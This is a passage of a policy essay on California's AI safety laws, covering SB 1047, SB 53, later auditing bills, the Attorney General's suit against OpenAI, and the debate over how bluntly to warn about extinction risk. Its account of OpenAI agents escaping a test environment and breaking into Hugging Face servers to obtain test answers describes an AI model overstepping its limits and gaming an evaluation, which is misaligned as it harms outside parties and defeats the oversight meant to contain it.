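California's next law was much closer to Ball's proposal than to Wiblin's. It dealt mainly with transparency and whistleblowers, and left audits for another year. Alexander's question was also partly answered. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, supported the new bill, and Newsom signed it, but other companies kept resisting. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections by August 2025. Meta then launched a political fundraising committee, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another.

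### From the expert group to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise the state on AI, listing Li first. The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about how they build and test models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) traces the design of SB 53 to this report. Under SB 53, companies choose and publish their own safety practices, and the state gets some ways to check their claims. Disclosure is also meant to give lawmakers evidence for later rules, which partly addresses Newsom's last objection.

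Wiener adopted the group's recommendations on 9 July 2025, when he expanded SB 53, which had been a smaller bill, into what his office called a *Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

The law applies to developers of models above a computing threshold, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, the bill defines catastrophic risk as the death or injury of at least 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

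| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Damage that counts as catastrophic | $500 million | Over $1 billion |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No |
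| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Duty of reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for later violations | $1 million |

SB 53's largest omission was liability for harm. The law requires developers to disclose what they do about catastrophic risk, but it does not require those measures to be adequate.

According to the California State Assembly's analysis, late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company with the full set of duties. Under SB 1047, the cap for the cheapest covered model would have been $10 million, though that bill allowed fines only after harm or an imminent threat. The amendments also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, exempted false statements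 that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Transformer reports that they removed an audit requirement as well.

The remaining whistleblower rules cover only employees in critical safety roles, according to the San Francisco Public Press. They protect these employees only if the problem they report has already injured or killed someone, or threatens a catastrophe. An engineer who noticed careless testing before anything went wrong might have no protection.

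SB 53 is hard to reconcile with parts of the veto message. Its main duties apply only to companies above set thresholds for computing power and revenue, so a small company with a dangerous specialised model is exempt from them. It also regulates developers instead of the businesses that use their models, which the policy-tracking firm MultiState (2025) singled out as unusual. A defender of Newsom could say that crude thresholds matter less in a law that mostly requires disclosure. That is reasonable, but it implies that he objected to how demanding SB 1047's duties were more than to whom they covered.

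When Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature had already passed a similar bill, Assemblymember Alex Bores's RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that California enacted its law first by giving up provisions on safety and liability. New York has since enacted its law, and Ziosi and colleagues count it and one in Illinois among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

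### The first test of SB 53

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, running in what should have been an isolated test environment, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, though a frontier safety law might be expected to cover such an event. Mission Local explains that the reporting rules cover only a limited set of incidents outside evaluations.

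There is little public evidence of enforcement in other respects. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Most of what the public learned about the attack came from OpenAI and from outside researchers the company chose to admit. The researchers agreed to examine only 18 days of activity and not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards or response had been adequate.

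Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, said more cautiously that the state could have begun setting up compulsory audits and requiring companies to prevent such losses of control. By then the bill would have required yearly audits, with or without OpenAI's consent. It is less certain that OpenAI would have been penalized. The Attorney General would have had to show that OpenAI had broken one of its duties under the bill, perhaps by ignoring its own protocol, and that this had led to harm or an imminent threat. The experimental models would also have had to exceed the bill's computing and cost thresholds.

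After the attack, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight House members who had written to Newsom against the bill, said they did not regret the letter, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. Asked about the veto, Newsom's spokesperson pointed to SB 53, which the governor's office said was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

### New laws and a lawsuit

The updating began on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills on auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 orders the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits required by state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still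 developing. The bills prepare for compulsory audits of frontier developers, but they do not themselves restore the yearly audit that SB 1047 would have required.

Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could require one. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. Newsom also asked for advice on requiring a "kill switch" and on extending incident reports to cover losses of control, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

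On 16 November the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes on its first page, neither written for AI. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested its models in secure conditions under constant oversight, even though it had ignored signs that agents were escaping and had failed to follow its own policies. The second is the public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Under this law, he argues that OpenAI's experiments endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

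Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is also seeking restitution and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, only 27 of which the company had made public. Counting 80 incidents as one violation each would bring the penalties to $400,000 across the two defendants. Counting the customers misled would bring them far higher. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders are likely to matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

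OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had found. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Two days after the suit, Newsom's office released the recommendations he had ordered, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They go further than SB 1047. The state would set baseline standards for all AI developers instead of leaving them to the companies, and would require independent testing during training as well as before and after release. It could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Most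 of this would need new legislation, and Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session in September.

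## Was the bill too weak, or the wrong thing to ask for?

Some people who worried about AI thought SB 1047 required too little. Several complained that Wiener's August amendments had left it weak, though some of them still wanted Newsom to sign it. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the bill was flawed from the first draft. He thought the drafters should have written a bill about human extinction, and that the one they wrote may have done more harm than good.

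### Was the amended bill weak?

Within days of the amendments, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that they had broken his heart. He thought the state could now use the bill only after something had gone badly wrong. He also expected companies worth billions of dollars to "make mincemeat" of a standard as soft as reasonable care. Lawsuits could take years, so a company might risk a dangerous release and leave its lawyers to deal with the consequences.

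Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, founders of the nonprofit Transparency Coalition, had admired the February version because it created a duty of care and a regulator to enforce it. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) wrote in *California SB 1047* that after the amendments, "requirements became suggestions". They compared the new bill to a law that held an offshore driller to account for negligence only after an oil spill. *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, was milder. It described the bill as having "a little less teeth", but it also reported that the Attorney General could seek an injunction only after a disaster.

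The final text contains no such limit. It let the Attorney General sue over any violation, whether or not anyone had been harmed, and seek an injunction or a declaration that the developer was breaking the law. It also kept penalties for violations that posed an imminent threat. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. So if a developer's tests had shown that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and the developer had prepared to release it anyway, the Attorney General could have gone to court before the release.

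The state could have tried to stop an imminent danger, but the critics were right about less urgent negligence. If a developer had skipped an audit, for example, the state could not have fined it and would have had difficulty getting an injunction.

The Attorney General would also have had to learn of the danger in time. A developer would have had up to 30 days after first using a model for anything beyond training and testing to submit a signed statement of compliance. The statement would have had to assess the risk that the developer's protocol would fail to prevent critical harm, but the model might already have been public when it arrived. Auditors would have reported once a year. A warning before release would probably have had to come from an employee, an incident report or the published protocol.

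Marcus still wanted Newsom to sign the bill, partly because the threat of a penalty after a disaster can change what companies do beforehand. Ketan Ramakrishnan, the Yale law professor, told him that liability law can't deter people who don't realise it applies to them, and SB 1047 would have made clear to AI developers that it does. But deterrence weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue it. For the largest risks, the bill depended on its rules about testing, security and release.

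### Was it too narrow?

Marcus also thought the bill covered too few kinds of harm. He feared that once it passed, legislators would decide that AI had "been taken care of" and neglect deepfakes, discrimination and disinformation. Eleveld and Jaisimha shared this fear. Wiener answered that SB 1047 was one of many AI bills before the legislature that year, and that he had supported several of the others.

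Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research institute, said in a CalMatters article that lawmakers had paid too much attention to existential risk. Hanna said they should consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it had already led to racial discrimination.

The fate of AB 2930, another 2024 bill, suggests that a broader bill would have had a harder time. It would have prohibited discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance and health care. CalMatters reports that, unlike SB 1047, it drew opposition from nearly 100 companies across many industries, including the drug maker Pfizer, the insurer Blue Shield and the dating company Bumble. A Senate committee narrowed it to employment, and its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it. Dean Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047* that laws about "high stakes" uses of AI tend to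 spread because American policymakers apply such terms to almost everything valuable, including casinos and ballparks in the case of "critical infrastructure".

### Soares's argument

MIRI is a research nonprofit best known for arguing that superintelligent AI, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone. Soares published his criticism in 2025 in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. At the time, he was promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the same theme.

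Soares had advised friends who helped draft SB 1047 to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction and the need for "regulations with teeth". One of them later told him that the veto had proved him wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law.

Soares drew the opposite lesson. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz saying that regulation would set the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance saying that it would entrench the largest technology companies. Soares took this to mean that politicians saw an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry, perhaps for the benefit of the firms already in it. He didn't blame them, arguing that people who really believed everyone might die would hardly ask for annual reports, and that listeners notice when a request doesn't match the stated concern.

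He described SB 1047 as a bill that "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports", which leaves out the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement and the duty of care. He was right that the bill was not presented as a response to the risk of extinction. Its opening findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The bill did cover loss of control, since critical harms could include those caused by a model acting with little human oversight, and reportable incidents could include the escape of a model's weights. But a legislator could have read those clauses without learning that some of the bill's supporters feared human extinction.

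In the comments on *A case for courage* on LessWrong, Soares said he would have preferred a bill that declared its purpose as addressing "a looming danger described by a variety of scientists and industry leaders", with provisions designed for that danger. He meant a different bill, not SB 1047 with a paragraph on extinction and a few more restrictions, but he didn't say what its provisions would be.

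Soares judged that SB 1047's effect on public debate was "somewhere between neutral and quite bad". Its visible harms might include turning Cruz and Vance against regulation, and leading prominent Democrats such as Newsom and Pelosi to settle on doing little. He suspected that the bill had also helped to keep extinction outside the "Overton window", the range of positions that people can voice in politics without being dismissed. Because a serious bill avoided the subject, everyone watching got the impression that serious people didn't raise it, and that safety reports could deal with most of the problem.

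Soares recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the debate, and would matter much more if it did pass. He warned that hindsight might have affected this memory. He also suggested that a different bill might have had a better chance, since Newsom vetoed the real one. Any chance is better than a known failure, but the drafters had to choose in early 2024, when they didn't know how Newsom would decide.

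Soares used "courage" to mean saying plainly what one thinks the real problem is. He thought people could do this while being polite and cooperating on smaller measures in the meantime. One of his examples of lacking courage is a person who privately thinks the danger is substantial but argues that even a tiny chance deserves attention because the stakes are so high. Calvin made a similar argument when he said that people who doubted the risk could support the bill because it would place little burden on them. But his argument was about how small the burden of the precautions would be, and a sceptic can accept it without being misled about what Calvin believes.

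Calling the bill timid also means assuming that its backers wanted to talk about extinction and held back. That may be true of some of the drafters Soares knew, but Encode's Revanur and Economic Security California's Olle were mainly concerned about lesser catastrophes, so a bill about the end of humanity would have reflected their concerns less candidly. Soares thought it commendable that Wiener was trying to deal with catastrophes short of extinction.

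### Would a stronger bill have won anyone over?

Soares's main critic in the discussion was Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Shlegeris agreed that people should state their concerns plainly. But he thought a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass, because it would have been easier to attack and fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He asked which opponents would have supported a stronger bill. The AI companies and investors who had lobbied against SB 1047 surely would not have. Soares didn't name anyone, and replied that he had no firm view on whether his version would have been more likely to pass.

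Many of the bill's opponents had already connected it with extinction, as members of Congress did in their letter to Wiener. The newsletter From the New World attacked the bill as a favour to "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believed in human extinction and funded one of its sponsors. Even Consumer Watchdog, which supported the bill, joked that its aim was to stop *Terminator 2* from coming true. These examples count against Soares's theory that politicians resisted the bill because they didn't know what it was about. He could answer that they had only seen the idea hinted at or used as an accusation, and that they would have responded better to a confident statement from the bill's author.

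The public might have accepted a stricter bill. A poll taken before the August amendments by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that favours regulation, found that 65 percent of Californians supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Most did not want it to be less aggressive. But the bill failed despite strong public support, so somewhat more support would probably not have changed the outcome.

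Another commenter doubted the stronger demand. They argued that someone who puts the chance of disaster at about 25 percent may think many ways of stopping AI would make things worse, and so can't honestly say "this should stop" without specifying how. The commenter drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who called for the end of the Shah's regime and did not foresee what would replace it. The objection applies especially to legislation, because a bill's drafters have to specify who must stop, what they must stop doing and who will check.

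Shlegeris also defended SB 1047 on its merits. He thought it would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it fell well short of the regulation he wanted. One commenter countered that the bill should have gone ahead only in a stronger form. That wasn't politically feasible, so there would have been no bill, which the commenter preferred to what actually happened.

### Campaigners for a pause supported the bill

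PauseAI wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, so it had more reason than most to find SB 1047 inadequate, but it endorsed the bill. It also organised protests at the offices of companies including Meta and OpenAI. Its chief executive, Joep Meindertsma, told CalMatters that he was happy to see so many AI bills clear the legislature. He worried that governments' desire to win the race to build AI would undermine their efforts to regulate it.

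Two days before the Assembly vote, PauseAI US executive director Holly Elmore argued for the bill against Palo Alto city council member Greg Tanaka in Doom Debates' *SB 1047 AI Regulation Debate* (2024). Elmore could support it and still call for a pause, because the bill did not prevent a stricter law later.

Other supporters were equally open about the bill's limits. Bengio and colleagues had called it the bare minimum. A year later the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm had sponsored SB 1047, described SB 53 in its AI Safety Newsletter as the "weaker sequel". So these supporters did not give anyone the idea that annual reports would solve the problem. Soares's worry makes more sense for a legislator who saw the bill but never read the letters.

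### What moved the Overton window?

By 2025 politicians in Washington were more willing to discuss extreme risks from AI. Shlegeris thought this was "almost entirely" because AI systems had become more capable. Soares gave more of the credit to people who had been speaking bluntly, and said congressional staff had already been receptive in the summer of 2023, well before the most striking advances. He also recalled a dinner in late 2024 at which the other guests, encouraged to speak their minds, suggested only that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The elected official at the table said the bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Shlegeris thought the story showed which concerns politicians take seriously, but little about how to express them.

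Soares's other evidence was the praise for his book. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what was politically acceptable, but added that success in 2025 didn't show that bluntness would have worked in 2023. Endorsing a book is also much easier than voting for a law, and most elected officials declined to comment. None of the members of Congress who praised the book in private had been willing to do so publicly.

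The campaign group ControlAI has used the blunt approach with legislators. Gabriel Alfour, who devised its plan, argued in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most policymakers had never heard of extinction risk. In his view, other policy groups worry about looking respectable because they think they need to persuade people, when they first need to inform them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits a three-person team at ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

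The same essay argues that extinction is the wrong message for the general public. It cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, which found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, even as talk of existential risk increased. This doesn't show that the talk reduced concern, since people may have grown used to AI for other reasons, but it is some evidence against the view that plain warnings build public alarm by themselves. ControlAI's results are more relevant to SB 1047 because they concern legislators, but signing a statement is easier than passing a bill over the objections of a state's largest industry.

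### What can the record test?

Soares's suggestion that SB 1047 hardened Newsom against regulation has not held up. He made it before September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, which Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* calls the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems. Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The evidence about Cruz and Vance is thin, because neither of the remarks Soares quotes mentions SB 1047, and opponents could make the same arguments against almost any technology regulation. When an interviewer later asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI were getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

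Marcus had predicted that if the bill failed, people would conclude that the technology industry always wins and "nobody will bother" to try again. But Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year, and New York passed its own law. Marcus also expected that passing a law would show that regulation and innovation could coexist. AI News' *California's new AI safety law shows regulation and innovation don't have to clash* (2025) reports that Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, drew that lesson from SB 53 the week Newsom signed it, which was too soon to tell. AI development has continued since the law took effect in January 2026, but SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have, so this doesn't show how much the stricter bill would have hindered innovation.

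California added two auditing laws within a year of SB 53, so the fear that a modest law would make legislators complacent looks exaggerated there. The danger in Washington is that Congress could adopt SB 53's terms and bar the states from going further, which would turn a law intended as a first step into the limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 would be a poor limit because California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

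Nobody introduced the bill Soares wanted, so the claim that it would have improved the debate is a guess. Shlegeris's claim that it would have been less likely to pass is also a guess, though Soares's own recollection supports him. His friend's belief that a slightly weaker SB 1047 might have become law is another guess. Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53, a year later, but it had no duty of care or compulsory audits, and it had the backing of a report from his own experts. These differences are too large for its passage to show that a small concession in 2024 would have been enough.
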